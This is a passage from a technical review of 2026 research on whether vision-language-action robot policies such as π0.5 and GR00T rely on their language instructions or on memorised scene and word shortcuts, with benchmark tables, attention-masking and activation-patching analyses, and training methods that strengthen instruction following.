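A policy that follows its instruction should keep doing the same task when only the wording changes, and switch tasks when the meaning changes. Results for OpenVLA-OFT from three of the studies show how a policy can fail at both. The table gives the share of episodes in which it completed the original instruction's task, whatever text it received.

| Instruction | Object | Goal |
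|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| False attribute for the object | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Another object in the scene | 97.6% | – |
| Blank | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| French translation | 97.6% | 15.2% |
| Arabic translation | 73.2% | 6.4% |

On Object, the meaning of the English instruction had almost no effect. The robot took the same item whether the instruction named it, named another or was missing. Yet an Arabic instruction with the correct meaning lowered its success rate by 25 points, even though it could succeed in those scenes with no instruction. On Spatial, all nine translations gave lower success rates (49% to 64%) than a blank instruction (83%). The foreign text must have disrupted the robot's movements as well as failing to convey the task.

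A likely explanation is that an instruction's similarity to the training sentences matters more than its meaning. The four LIBERO suites contain only 40 tasks, each with one instruction. The network turns an instruction into numbers that influence every movement, and during training it learns how to use the numbers for those 40 instructions. "Pick up the white bowl" probably produces numbers close to those for "pick up the black bowl", so the robot behaves as usual. An Arabic translation, or a request within a long remark, produces numbers unlike any from training, so the robot's movements are unpredictable.

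On Goal, the same policy may treat each familiar sentence as a task identifier, which would explain why a wrong adjective doesn't hurt its performance and a correct translation is almost useless to it.

Neither a drop in success after rewording nor stable success is therefore evidence that a policy understands its instructions. A better test keeps the starting point the same and changes the wording and the meaning separately. The Goal-100 test in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* does this with ten Goal tasks and ten starting states for each. The policy receives the original instruction, a paraphrase and the instruction for another task, all with the same initial view. But every Goal task was familiar in that scene, so a policy could switch tasks correctly just by recognising the sentence. Running the same comparison in LIBERO-CF's scenes would test the policy on another task that it had never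 practised there.

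## 2026: How the instruction reaches the robot's action

Behavioural tests can show that a robot went to the wrong object, but not which fault inside the policy sent it there. The policy may have failed to find the named object in the image, or it may have found the object and moved somewhere else anyway. In 2026, several teams looked for the cause by measuring what happens inside trained policies and by disabling individual connections while the policies ran.

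*Seeing Is Not Reaching* goes furthest in this direction. It starts with a behavioural test that distinguishes two shortcuts. In the scene shortcut, the arm does the scene's usual task, and in the instruction shortcut, it goes to where the named object stood in training.

### Telling the two shortcuts apart

Moving the target doesn't show which shortcut a robot is using. Suppose the usual task in one training scene was to pick up the soup, which always stood at place A. The experimenter swaps the soup with another object and asks for the soup again. If the arm still goes to A, the robot may be responding to the scene alone, or it may have learned to go to A whenever the instruction contains the word "soup".

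Asking for a different object in the original scene does separate them. Suppose this scene also has butter at place C, but the butter was at place B in the recordings where it was the target. If the instruction is to pick up the butter, a policy using a scene shortcut moves the arm to A, one using an instruction shortcut moves it to B, and one that locates the butter in the image moves it to C.

The researchers ran both tests on six VLAs, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite in which these three places differ. Two of the policies, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, are designed for modest hardware, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that generates movements token by token. The researchers recorded only where the gripper first closed, so that poor handling of the object wouldn't affect the result. The table leaves out the few cases where the gripper first closed somewhere else.

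| Policy | Episodes per test | Target moved: on the target | Target moved: at its training place | New request: at the scene's usual place | New request: at the named object's training place | New request: on the named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
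| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first five policies behaved almost identically when the target moved, but they differed when the request changed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene, while π0 and π0-FAST went to where the named object used to stand, as π0.5 usually did. The new request changed π0's destination in nearly every episode, but π0 never closed its gripper on the named object.

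### Attention to the named object

π0.5 was the only policy that sometimes reached a moved target, which suggests that it can locate a named object in the image. To investigate, the researchers measured its attention.

All these policies contain transformers, which divide their input into tokens. Some tokens stand for small patches of a camera image, others for pieces of words, and in π0.5 a further set, the action tokens, stands for the movements that the network is about to produce. In every layer, each token takes in information from other tokens, and attention is the set of weights that determines how much it takes from each. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, write the calculation as

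softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d* + *M*) *V*.

*Q* and *K* each contain a vector of length *d* for every token, and their product scores how well each pair of tokens matches. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and *V* contains the information passed between tokens. *M* is zero wherever information may pass from one token to another. Changing an entry to −∞ makes the corresponding weight zero, which blocks that transfer in that layer. This technique, called attention masking, lets researchers cut a connection without retraining the network or altering its input.

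*Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved nine objects and measured the attention from the tokens of each object's name to the image patches that contained it. In π0.5, the moved object received 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In four of the other policies, the object received only 0.8 to 1.5 times the average even when named.

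In PaliGemma, the vision-language model that all three π policies build on, attention also goes from a name to the moved object. π0.5 kept this pattern after its general robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it before they were fine-tuned on LIBERO.

However, attending to the right object rarely led π0.5 to grasp it. In the scenes with a new request, π0.5's name tokens gave the named object 4.5 times the image's average attention and the object at its training place 2.3 times, but the gripper closed on the named object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

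### Cutting the two routes

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. On the image route, the image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction's tokens. The researchers masked each route in every layer and repeated the test with moved targets.

They also counted reaches more strictly, excluding those in two of the five tasks. In these two tasks, the target happened to be where the policy had learned to pick up other objects, so a memorised movement could have reached it. Episodes from these tasks stayed in the total, so the highest possible score was 120 out of 200.

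| Policy | Route cut | Reached the moved target | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5 | Image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5 | Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5 | Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0 | Image | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0 | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| π0 | Both | 2 | 128 | 19 |

The last column includes the two tasks left out of the strict count, which is why completed tasks can outnumber reaches.

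Cutting the image route eliminated π0.5's correct reaches, so the policy had been using the target's current location when it acted. Correct reaches more than doubled with the direct route cut, which means that route had been drawing the arm away from the target. Cutting both routes removed almost all of the extra reaches, so those reaches depended on the image route. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave 35 correct reaches with no cut, none without the image route and 71 without the direct route.

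In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. In the repeat, it did so in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route and 213 of 250 without the image route. Locating the object and remembering its usual place lead to the same movement in these scenes, so training on ordinary demonstrations does little to favour one over the other.

Another experiment added information to the direct route instead of removing it. In the orange juice task, the researchers let the action tokens read an instruction for a different object while the image tokens read no instruction. The gripper closed at that object's training place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when neither set of tokens read an instruction. In the alphabet soup task, the gripper closed at the soup's training place in 29 of 50 episodes when both sets of tokens read the scene's normal instruction,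 and in 9 when the action tokens read a different one or none. An instruction read through the direct route can therefore send the gripper to a memorised place, at least in these two tasks.

The researchers built a correction method from these cuts, but their explanation covers only one policy in five simulated pick-up tasks with one robot arm, and it does not extend to π0. In π0, cutting the direct route changed nothing, while cutting the image route sent many reaches to the other of the suite's two training places. Information about the memorised place therefore seems to reach π0's arm mainly through the image tokens.

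The cuts also don't fully separate memory from locating the object. π0.5's instruction tokens already contain information from the image when the action tokens attend to them, so the direct route may also carry some information about the current scene. With both routes cut, the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 episodes, so the scene itself must account for some of its tendency to go there.

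### Similar cuts in familiar scenes

Shi and colleagues had already made similar cuts in May 2026, on LIBERO's ordinary tasks with nothing moved. They measured π0.5's success rates, given in per cent, over 200 episodes per suite.

| Connection cut | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Action tokens cannot read the instruction's words | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.0 | 97.0 |
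| Action tokens cannot read any text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 | 96.5 |
| Images and text cannot read each other | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Images and text cannot read each other, and action tokens cannot read text | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 | 10.5 |
| Action tokens cannot read images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

On Goal, where the policy needs the instruction, π0.5 still succeeded 96.5% of the time when its action tokens could not attend to any text. Its image tokens must therefore have carried enough of the instruction to distinguish ten tasks. When image and text tokens could not attend to each other, success fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

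On Long, the same cut reduced success to zero, but also hiding the text from the action tokens brought it back up to 71.5%. The policy did far better with even less information, so a lack of information cannot explain the zero. Text tokens cut off from the images probably produced unfamiliar signals that disrupted the action. With all the text hidden, the results resemble those that Fang and colleagues got by giving π0.5 a blank instruction.

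The text also includes a start marker and a line break, which have no meaning of their own. Hiding only these two from the action tokens lowered success on Long to 57.5%, a larger drop than hiding the instruction's words caused. The network may store information from other tokens in them, or it may depend on their presence.

OpenVLA failed every episode when its action tokens were cut off from the text. That text includes a fixed question wrapped around the instruction, so the result does not show how much the instruction's own words mattered. Shi and colleagues say that cutting a connection tests whether it is necessary under that particular intervention. They suggest activation patching to test whether the information it carries is sufficient.

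### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching copies some of a network's internal values, called activations, from a donor run into a recipient run. If the robot's movement then changes as expected from the copied information, that information influences the movement.

In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) designed pairs of runs that distinguish an object's identity from its location. For example, the donor's instruction might be to pick up a banana on the left, with an apple on the right. In the recipient run, the objects are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the apple, so the arm would normally go left. If the activations copied from the donor encode "banana", the arm should go right, where the banana now is, but if they encode "the target is on the left", it should still go left. Other pairs keep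 the instruction fixed and swap only the objects, so that copying a location redirects the arm while copying an identity does not.

To measure the effect, they compared the arm's original predicted path τₒ, its path after patching τₚ, and a reference path τᵣ, which the policy predicts when the instruction names the other object in the recipient's scene:

*E* = ⟨τₚ − τₒ, τᵣ − τₒ⟩ / ‖τᵣ − τₒ‖².

*E* is 0 if patching does not move the path towards the reference at all, and 1 if it moves it the whole way.

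In all three policies tested, including π0.5, patching the noun's token in the early and middle layers determined which object the arm went to. In later layers, other text tokens carried the object's location, and in π0.5 the image tokens did too. These results support an image route in π0.5 and confirm that the direct route can carry locations taken from the current image.

Most of this information reached the action module through a few adjacent layers. In π0.5, patching three neighbouring connections moved the path more than 70% of the way to the reference. Swann and colleagues then restricted π0.5's action module to three of its 18 connections. The restricted policy completed 67 of 100 trials on a real robot, compared with 64 for the original. The patching tests covered only the first predicted movements of an episode, so these trials are evidence that the three connections are also enough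 for whole tasks.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to compare different changes to the instruction. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's Long tasks. After altering the instruction, they restored the activations from the normal instruction one layer at a time and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed.

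Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to a reversed direction, such as "the right plate" instead of "the left plate". They reacted much less to synonyms, more general words, and the names of objects that were not in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, although a synonym preserves the task and an absent object makes it impossible. The usual pairing of scene and task in Long may explain this, because it lets the policy identify the object without the noun.

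Wulff and Cangelosi measured every error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that obeys will depart from the demonstration, and so will a policy that becomes erratic. The strong reaction to directions is therefore evidence that they influence the policy, but not that the policy understands them. Makowski and colleagues' experiments, which deleted words from navigators' instructions, leave the same question open. The result for directions also comes from a narrower set of tasks than the others, because only some of the Long instructions contain a direction.

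The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 need particular caution. Full patching requires a separate run for each layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. It multiplies the difference between the normal and altered activations by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to a small change in each activation. On the layers where they ran both methods, the results correlated at 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the approximation gave the effect the wrong sign.

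### Information that the action does not use

Another common method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the requested object, from a network's activations. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used probes on policies that were asked for an object other than the usual target in a familiar scene. The probes identified the requested object accurately, but the arm mostly went to the usual target. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 headed for the usual target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 96.5% and 1.3%. On a real arm, π0.5 headed for the usual target in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

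A successful probe is weak evidence that a policy uses the information it recovers. The instruction is part of the input, so a probe can find it in the activations unless the network has discarded it, but the part of the network that produces movements need not use it. Recovering the word "butter" also does not show that the network has located the butter in the image.

Attention has a similar weakness. An attention weight determines how much one token takes from another, but later layers may not use that information, or other information may outweigh it. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* cut π0.5's direct route, the model's correct reaches more than doubled, but the action tokens' attention to the moved target hardly changed, so an attention map would not have shown the effect.

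Jiang and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, in which π0.5 went to the scene's usual place in only 36 of 200 episodes after a new request. Some of the difference may come from the choice of objects. The Object suite has only two training places for its targets, so many requested objects must share a training place with the scene's usual target. When they do, both shortcuts lead to the same place. Jiang and colleagues scored trials by object, so they would have recorded a move to the usual target whichever shortcut the robot took. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used only pairs of objects with different training places.

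This cannot be the whole explanation. Where the training places differ, an instruction shortcut should often have taken the arm to a third object, but in almost all of Jiang and colleagues' trials with π0.5, the arm went to one of the two objects they were tracking. The teams may have used differently trained versions of the policy. They also scored different events, a committed approach in one study and the first closing of the gripper in the other. Running the same version of π0.5 on both sets of requests and recording both the place and the object would show which shortcut is more common.

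## 2026: Recombined instructions and instructions about manner

A robot that has learned to put a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove should also be able to put the bottle on the stove. If it relies on shortcuts, it may fail, or in some tests succeed for the wrong reason. Both happened in BeTTER, an April 2026 benchmark of simulated household tasks described in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The researchers tested three policies: π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. The recombination tests use only objects, places and movements that these policies know from training, so poor motor skill is unlikely to explain a failure.

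### A word that triggers a movement

In the coffee-making task, the robot has to take one of two objects, one red and one blue. One stands at the top of the scene and the other at the bottom. In training, the instructions used colour words when the red object was at the bottom, and the words "top" and "bottom" when it was at the top. The test swapped these pairings. The table shows how often, in per cent, each policy grasped the correct object.

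| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" (now at the top) | "blue" (now at the bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |

A policy that ignored the words would average about 50% over each pair. GR00T scored 5%, and a policy can only be wrong that consistently if the word affects what it does. In training, "red" always went with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down in response to "red" when the red object was at the top.

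The same habit explains GR00T's perfect scores. "Top" and "bottom" require the same movements in both layouts, so a policy that tied each word to a movement would score 100% with the spatial words and 0% with the colours. GR00T came within five points of that pattern, so its 100% is no evidence that it understood the spatial words. This is an instruction shortcut, as when π0 reached for the place where a named object used to stand.

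Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object. With the spatial words, it scored 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom", an average of 65%. The words did have some effect, since it sometimes took the lower object when asked for the bottom one but never when asked for the top one.

π0.5 was close to guessing and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that "red" pulled the arm down while the image pulled it up, and the two cancelled out. That cannot explain its 50% with "bottom", for which the trained movement was still correct. All the scores are multiples of five, which would fit 20 trials per instruction, and with so few trials most of π0.5's results are hard to tell from chance.

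### Always starting with the burger

Another BeTTER task tests the order of steps. The policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. The test asked for fries and then a drink. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Burger, then fries (trained) | Burger, then drink (trained) | Fries, then drink (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
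| Being-H0.5 | 65 | 40 | 0 |

When asked for the new sequence, the policies tended to reach for the burger. Every training episode began with that movement, so in training the instruction gave no information about what to do first and became useful only once the burger was packed.

The policies also used the scene to judge how far they had got. Training episodes started with two burgers on the table and continued with one. When the researchers started an episode with a single burger and an instruction to pack a burger first, the policies skipped the burger and went straight to the fries.

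The movements in the sequence test were slightly less familiar to the robot than intended. It had only ever picked up fries after packing a burger, so its arm had always started from a different position. This difference might make the robot clumsy with the fries, but it doesn't explain well why it would reach for the burger.

The difficulty seems to come partly from giving π0.5 both tasks at once. Xu and colleagues found that it could do two tasks in either order when it received a separate instruction for each, even when the wording changed. Their harder test put both tasks in one instruction.

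### Getting half of the instruction right

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) recombined objects and destinations from LIBERO's Goal suite, where every task starts from the same scene. They chose five new pairs, such as the wine bottle and the stove, and reused the wording of the familiar instructions. The scene always contained the other objects and destinations, so one word was not enough to identify the task, unlike in the early grid-world splits. The researchers ran 150 trials per pair on released policies and recorded which task the robot completed first. The figures are percentages.

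| Policy | Success on familiar pairs | New pair: done as asked | New pair: familiar task with the same object | New pair: familiar task with the same destination | New pair: another familiar task | New pair: no task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 38.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.4 | 50.9 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| π0-FAST | 88.8 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 |
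| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 39.3 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 31.3 |

The averages for new pairs combine very different success rates. π0-FAST succeeded 88% of the time at putting cream cheese on the plate but at most 7.3% of the time on any of the other four pairs.

In these failures, the policies used the instruction, but only enough of it to select a similar familiar task. When they did a familiar task instead of the new one, it shared the new task's object or destination in at least 97% of cases. Only two or three of the ten familiar tasks are related to each new instruction in this way, so a policy that picked a familiar task at random would do a related one about a quarter of the time. When π0.5 was asked to put the bottle on the stove, for example, it picked up the bottle and put it on the rack. Yang and colleagues see these failures as consistent with policies choosing the task from the image,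 but the image is the same for all ten Goal tasks, so it cannot determine which familiar task the robot does.

Other studies describe much the same behaviour. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 381 trials in which they had changed π0.5's scene or instruction. The model repeated the original task in 52% of these trials and did another familiar task in 15%. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed that policies faced with new combinations often fail to find the right target but can still handle it once the arm is nearby.

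Yang and colleagues also trained their own policies on demonstrations in which the cube always went on the plate of the same colour. With four colours, this left 12 mismatched combinations for the test. π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on the matching pairs and between 1.1% and 8.4% on the mismatched ones. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours and 9 of 60 with different ones.

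These demonstrations fit two rules equally well: put the cube on the plate named in the instruction, or put it on the plate that matches the cube. A low score shows that the policies did not learn the first rule from this data, but it does not show that they were incapable of learning it. Yang and colleagues then added a training method that uses instructions for the missing combinations but no new demonstrations. Success on those combinations rose to between 64.3% and 84.2% in simulation and to 43 of 60 trials on the real arm.

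Training on more varied data may also help. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general-purpose policy that, according to its developers, can do new combinations of tasks without further training. They used a larger and more diverse dataset and more varied prompts. They acknowledge that with so much data it is hard to tell what is new to the policy, which is easy to tell with the small, controlled datasets of BeTTER and Yang's team.

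### Does lost visual detail explain the failures?

The BeTTER paper attributes such failures to the way developers adapt vision-language models for robots. A policy has to react quickly, so it usually runs on a fairly small network and receives low-resolution camera images, such as 224 by 224 pixels. The paper argues that this removes the detail needed to link words to objects and to plan, so the policy falls back on memorised movements.

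Their main evidence comes from a vision-language model, InternVL-3.5, answering questions about images and videos. They made the model smaller, gave it further training on image, text and robot data, and finally limited it to one small image at a time.

| Version | Locating objects | Planning the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.5 | 40.80 |
| 2 billion parameters | 6.0 | 33.38 |
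| 2 billion, with further training | 29.5 | 31.95 |
| The same, with one 224-pixel image | 7.5 | 31.95 |

The smaller image made it harder for this model to locate objects but did not affect its planning score, so image size is a poor explanation for why policies reach for the burger first. The model is also not one of the three policies that failed the BeTTER tests, and the researchers did not retest those policies with larger images.

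The coffee results can also be explained without any loss of detail. A policy with perfect vision could still learn that "red" means "move down", because that rule always worked in training. GR00T's image and language networks stayed frozen while it trained on BeTTER's tasks, so it must have learned the rule in the remaining parts, which connect those networks to its movements. In a different test, π0.5 correctly refused, in 85% of trials, a red block that stood in for a red apple, so at least one policy could see finer differences than red versus blue.

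Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, provides stronger evidence that lost detail is not the whole cause. π0 succeeded in 9% of trials on 20 tasks that recombined parts of LIBERO tasks. Success rose to 69% when Li gave it the instruction for one familiar task and switched to the instruction for another partway through. Blending the internal states that π0 had produced for the two familiar instructions raised success to 83%. The network's weights and camera images were the same throughout, so its vision was good enough for these tasks, but it usually could not produce the right sequence of movements from one new sentence.

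Li's result has limits. Li chose the two instructions and when to switch between them, and those choices are a large part of the problem the policy had failed to solve. Switching instructions also left OpenVLA-OFT at 0% and another policy, UniVLA, at 2%. Because π0 goes to remembered places, it needs little visual detail when objects stay where they were in training. Lost detail could matter more when objects move or the table is cluttered.

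The training pairings are therefore a better-supported explanation for the coffee and burger results than image resolution. Training the same policies on larger images with the same pairings would test this directly, as would keeping the small images but using both colour and spatial words in both layouts.

### Instructions about how to act

People tell robots how to do something as well as what to do, for example to grasp a carrot by its green end or to lower the gripper further before closing it. Park and colleagues tested on the four SimplerEnv tasks whether policies use such advice. They collected failed episodes and had a vision-language model watch each one and write a correction of one or two sentences. Of the 50 corrections the researchers checked, 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

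They then reran each failed episode from the same starting point in three ways. The first was a plain retry with new random noise in the policy. The second kept the original noise and added the correction to the instruction, and the third added a reversed correction (for example, with "left" changed to "right"). Across 390 failures of three general VLAs, the retry succeeded in 28.2% of cases, the correction in 12.8% and the reversed correction in 11.8%.

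Retries did better than corrections even when both were given the same new random noise, so the noise does not explain the difference. In that comparison, which included two policies designed to follow instructions more closely, the retry succeeded in 20.9% of cases, the correction in 10.8% and the reversed correction in 10.5%. The added length does not explain it either, because adding a sentence that only asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed recovered 19.7% of the failures, even with the original noise. Something in the wording of the corrections did harm, although the policies made little use of what the corrections meant.

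### A new instruction for each segment

Each recording has a single instruction, which stays the same while the robot approaches, grasps and carries an object. Park and colleagues suspected that this teaches policies to use the instruction only to identify the task. They divided 43,771 recordings from BridgeData V2 into segments and had a language model write a sentence about the robot's movements in each segment. They then trained five kinds of policy with these sentences added to the original instructions. For each, they also trained a control in the same way with the original instructions alone.

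To test whether the policies now followed directions, the researchers compared the arm's path after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. For example, if the correction was to move left, the first path should lie further left than the second. The paths differed in the expected direction in 84.4% of episodes for the policies trained on segments and 52.7% for the controls, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

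The movements were often small, with a median difference of 1.74 centimetres between the two paths, compared with 0.15 for the controls. The median was largest for π0, at 4.33 centimetres. An arm can move the right way and still miss the spoon by a centimetre, which may be one reason success did not reliably improve. Corrections recovered 12.1% of failures for the policies trained on segments, compared with 5.9% for the controls, but plain retries recovered 14.4%.

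The training did make live guidance much less harmful. When a vision-language model watched the robot and gave it a new instruction every eight steps, the controls' average success rate fell from 50.9% to 37.8%. For the policies trained on segments, it fell only from 52.8% to 50.8%. The new training sentences both described movements and changed during the task, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

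### SIMPLER-IN: conditions stated only in words

A retry can fix many failures on the usual tasks, so their success rates reveal little about whether a robot took advice. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, in which the images do not show one of the conditions for success:

- **Path.** A transparent barrier that the camera cannot see blocks part of the space around a carrot. The instruction tells the robot to approach from the far or near side and to leave the same way.
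- **Grasp.** The robot has to hold the carrot by its green end or its orange end.
- **Place.** The robot has to put a spoon on the far or near half of a towel.

Each policy ran 24 episodes per task, 12 with each version of the condition. For five policies combined, the table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the basic task and, after the slash, the percentage of those successes in which it also met the stated condition.

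| Policies | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 14.2 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 54.5 | 50.8 / 52.5 |
| Controls | 8.3 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 23.3 / 46.4 |
| Trained on segments | 20.8 / 0.0 | 42.5 / 35.3 | 37.5 / 44.4 |

In Grasp and Place, a robot that ignored the condition would meet it half the time, and none of the groups did clearly better than that. The zeros in Path are less informative because one panel of the barrier stands between the carrot and the plate. A robot that carries the carrot straight to the plate passes over that panel whichever side is open. Ignoring the instruction would therefore give a score near 0% in Path, whereas it would give about 50% in BeTTER's coffee task.

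The segment sentences included few examples relevant to these conditions. While 83.5% of them mention a direction of movement, only 0.24% mention the far or near part of something, and 0.004% (about 11 of 272,662) identify part of an object by colour, like the green end of the carrot. The policies had learned to respond to words like "left" and "lower", but not to other kinds of advice.

Policies can learn to follow more kinds of instructions when the demonstrations include them. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineVLA*, trained a two-armed robot on a mixture of plain instructions and detailed descriptions of each movement. They tested it on pairs of instructions that differed in one detail while the scene stayed nearly the same. Training on the mixture instead of plain instructions alone raised the score out of 100 from 60 to 78 for the direction of approach, from 24 to 47 for choosing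 between a standing and a lying object, and from 60 to 64 for using the requested arm. The scores include partial credit for completed steps, so they are not the share of trials in which the robot obeyed.

The robot had practised both versions of each of these instructions. Hu and colleagues also tested a combination it had not practised, using the left arm to put something in the right-hand bowl. The policy trained on plain instructions scored 0, and the one trained on the mixture scored 10. The detailed descriptions had made the second policy somewhat better at choosing the arm, but it still failed to combine that arm with the new target.

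## 2020–2026: Training agents to depend on the instruction

Researchers have tried to make agents depend more on their instructions by changing the training data, the training loss, and the way robot training alters a pretrained vision-language model. Any of these changes can also raise success for other reasons, such as a steadier grasp or better recognition of unfamiliar rooms. Higher success is therefore evidence that an agent depends more on its instructions only if the agent would usually fail the test by ignoring them.

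### Counterfactual examples in navigation

In *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) added training routes that had no human-written instructions. One network picks routes on which the navigator currently does badly, another writes an instruction for each, and the navigator trains on both. The researchers compared 17,000 routes chosen this way with 17,000 random ones. In new Room-to-Room houses, the Speaker-Follower agent's success rate was 29.9% without extra routes, 36.1% with the random routes and 38.8% with the chosen ones. Two other agents scored about two points higher with the chosen routes than with the random ones.

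More routes through the same buildings pair the same view with more instructions, which should make the words more useful. But the test routes were still shortest paths, which an agent can often complete with little help from the words. The gain may also come mainly from the routes rather than the instructions. In the later experiment by Zhu, Singh and colleagues, pretraining on instructions for the wrong routes still gave half the benefit.

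Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation*, kept the instruction and the correct moves but changed what the agent saw. They mixed the image features *z* of one route with the features *z*′ of another:

*z̃* = *u* · *z* + (1 − *u*) · *z*′.

Training searches for the mixture closest to the original (*u* near 1) that still changes the agent's chosen moves, then teaches the agent to make the original moves anyway. In new houses, the best version of their agent rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, though random mixtures alone gave 52.4%. This training makes an agent less sensitive to incidental visual detail, but the agent might then rely more on either its instruction or the typical shape of a route. Neither team gave its trained agents a different instruction from the same starting point, so their results are evidence that the agents navigate better,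 but not that they rely more on their instructions.

### Several instructions for one view

A more direct approach is to give the same view several instructions that require different movements. An agent that ignores the words then cannot fit the training data. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, express this as a bound. Let *c* be the simple command that a movement amounts to, such as "turn left". The command depends only on the movement, so it cannot carry more information about the instruction than the movement does:

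I(*a*; ℓ | *v*) ≥ I(*c*; ℓ | *v*) = H(*c* | *v*) − H(*c* | ℓ, *v*).

If four commands are equally common in a view and each instruction leads to exactly one of them, the instruction provides at least 2 bits of information about the movement. If the robot always goes straight, the minimum is zero. The earlier bound, H(ℓ | *v*), limits how much an instruction can help, while this one gives a minimum.

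Few existing datasets have several recordings from the same view, so Glossop and colleagues generate the missing ones:

1. A program cuts each recording into simple movements, such as turning left or going forward.
2. Where one movement ends and the next begins, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed, along with the matching simple command.
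3. A small policy trained only on simple commands produces the movement.
4. The VLA trains on the original and the generated examples together.

The method creates no new images, so the VLA learns only how each alternative begins. Human judges found about 70% of the generated instructions accurate.

The researchers tested a wheeled robot on 27 instructions, with five trials each. The results for the individual instructions add up to 68 successes in 135 trials for the VLA with generated examples and 23 for the same VLA without them. This is a gain of 33 percentage points, although the paper reports 27. Four pairs of instructions differed only in the words "left" and "right", which makes them the best test of instruction dependence. On these, the VLA with generated examples succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the standard VLA in 12. Ten of the standard VLA's 12 successes came from passing a pillar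 on the side the instruction named, which the VLA with generated examples did in only two of ten trials. The overall gain is large, but the evidence that the robot became better at obeying these two words is mixed.

The results from a robot arm are clearer. With only the relevant objects on the table, the VLA trained with generated examples (the augmented VLA) succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the standard VLA in 32. With distractors added, the standard VLA fell to 19, while the augmented VLA's results add up to 32, although the paper gives the total as 35. The generated examples clearly helped only when the robot had to choose between objects, as one would expect if it depended more on the instruction. The standard VLA put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when asked to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked, which would fit a habit of going to the plate.

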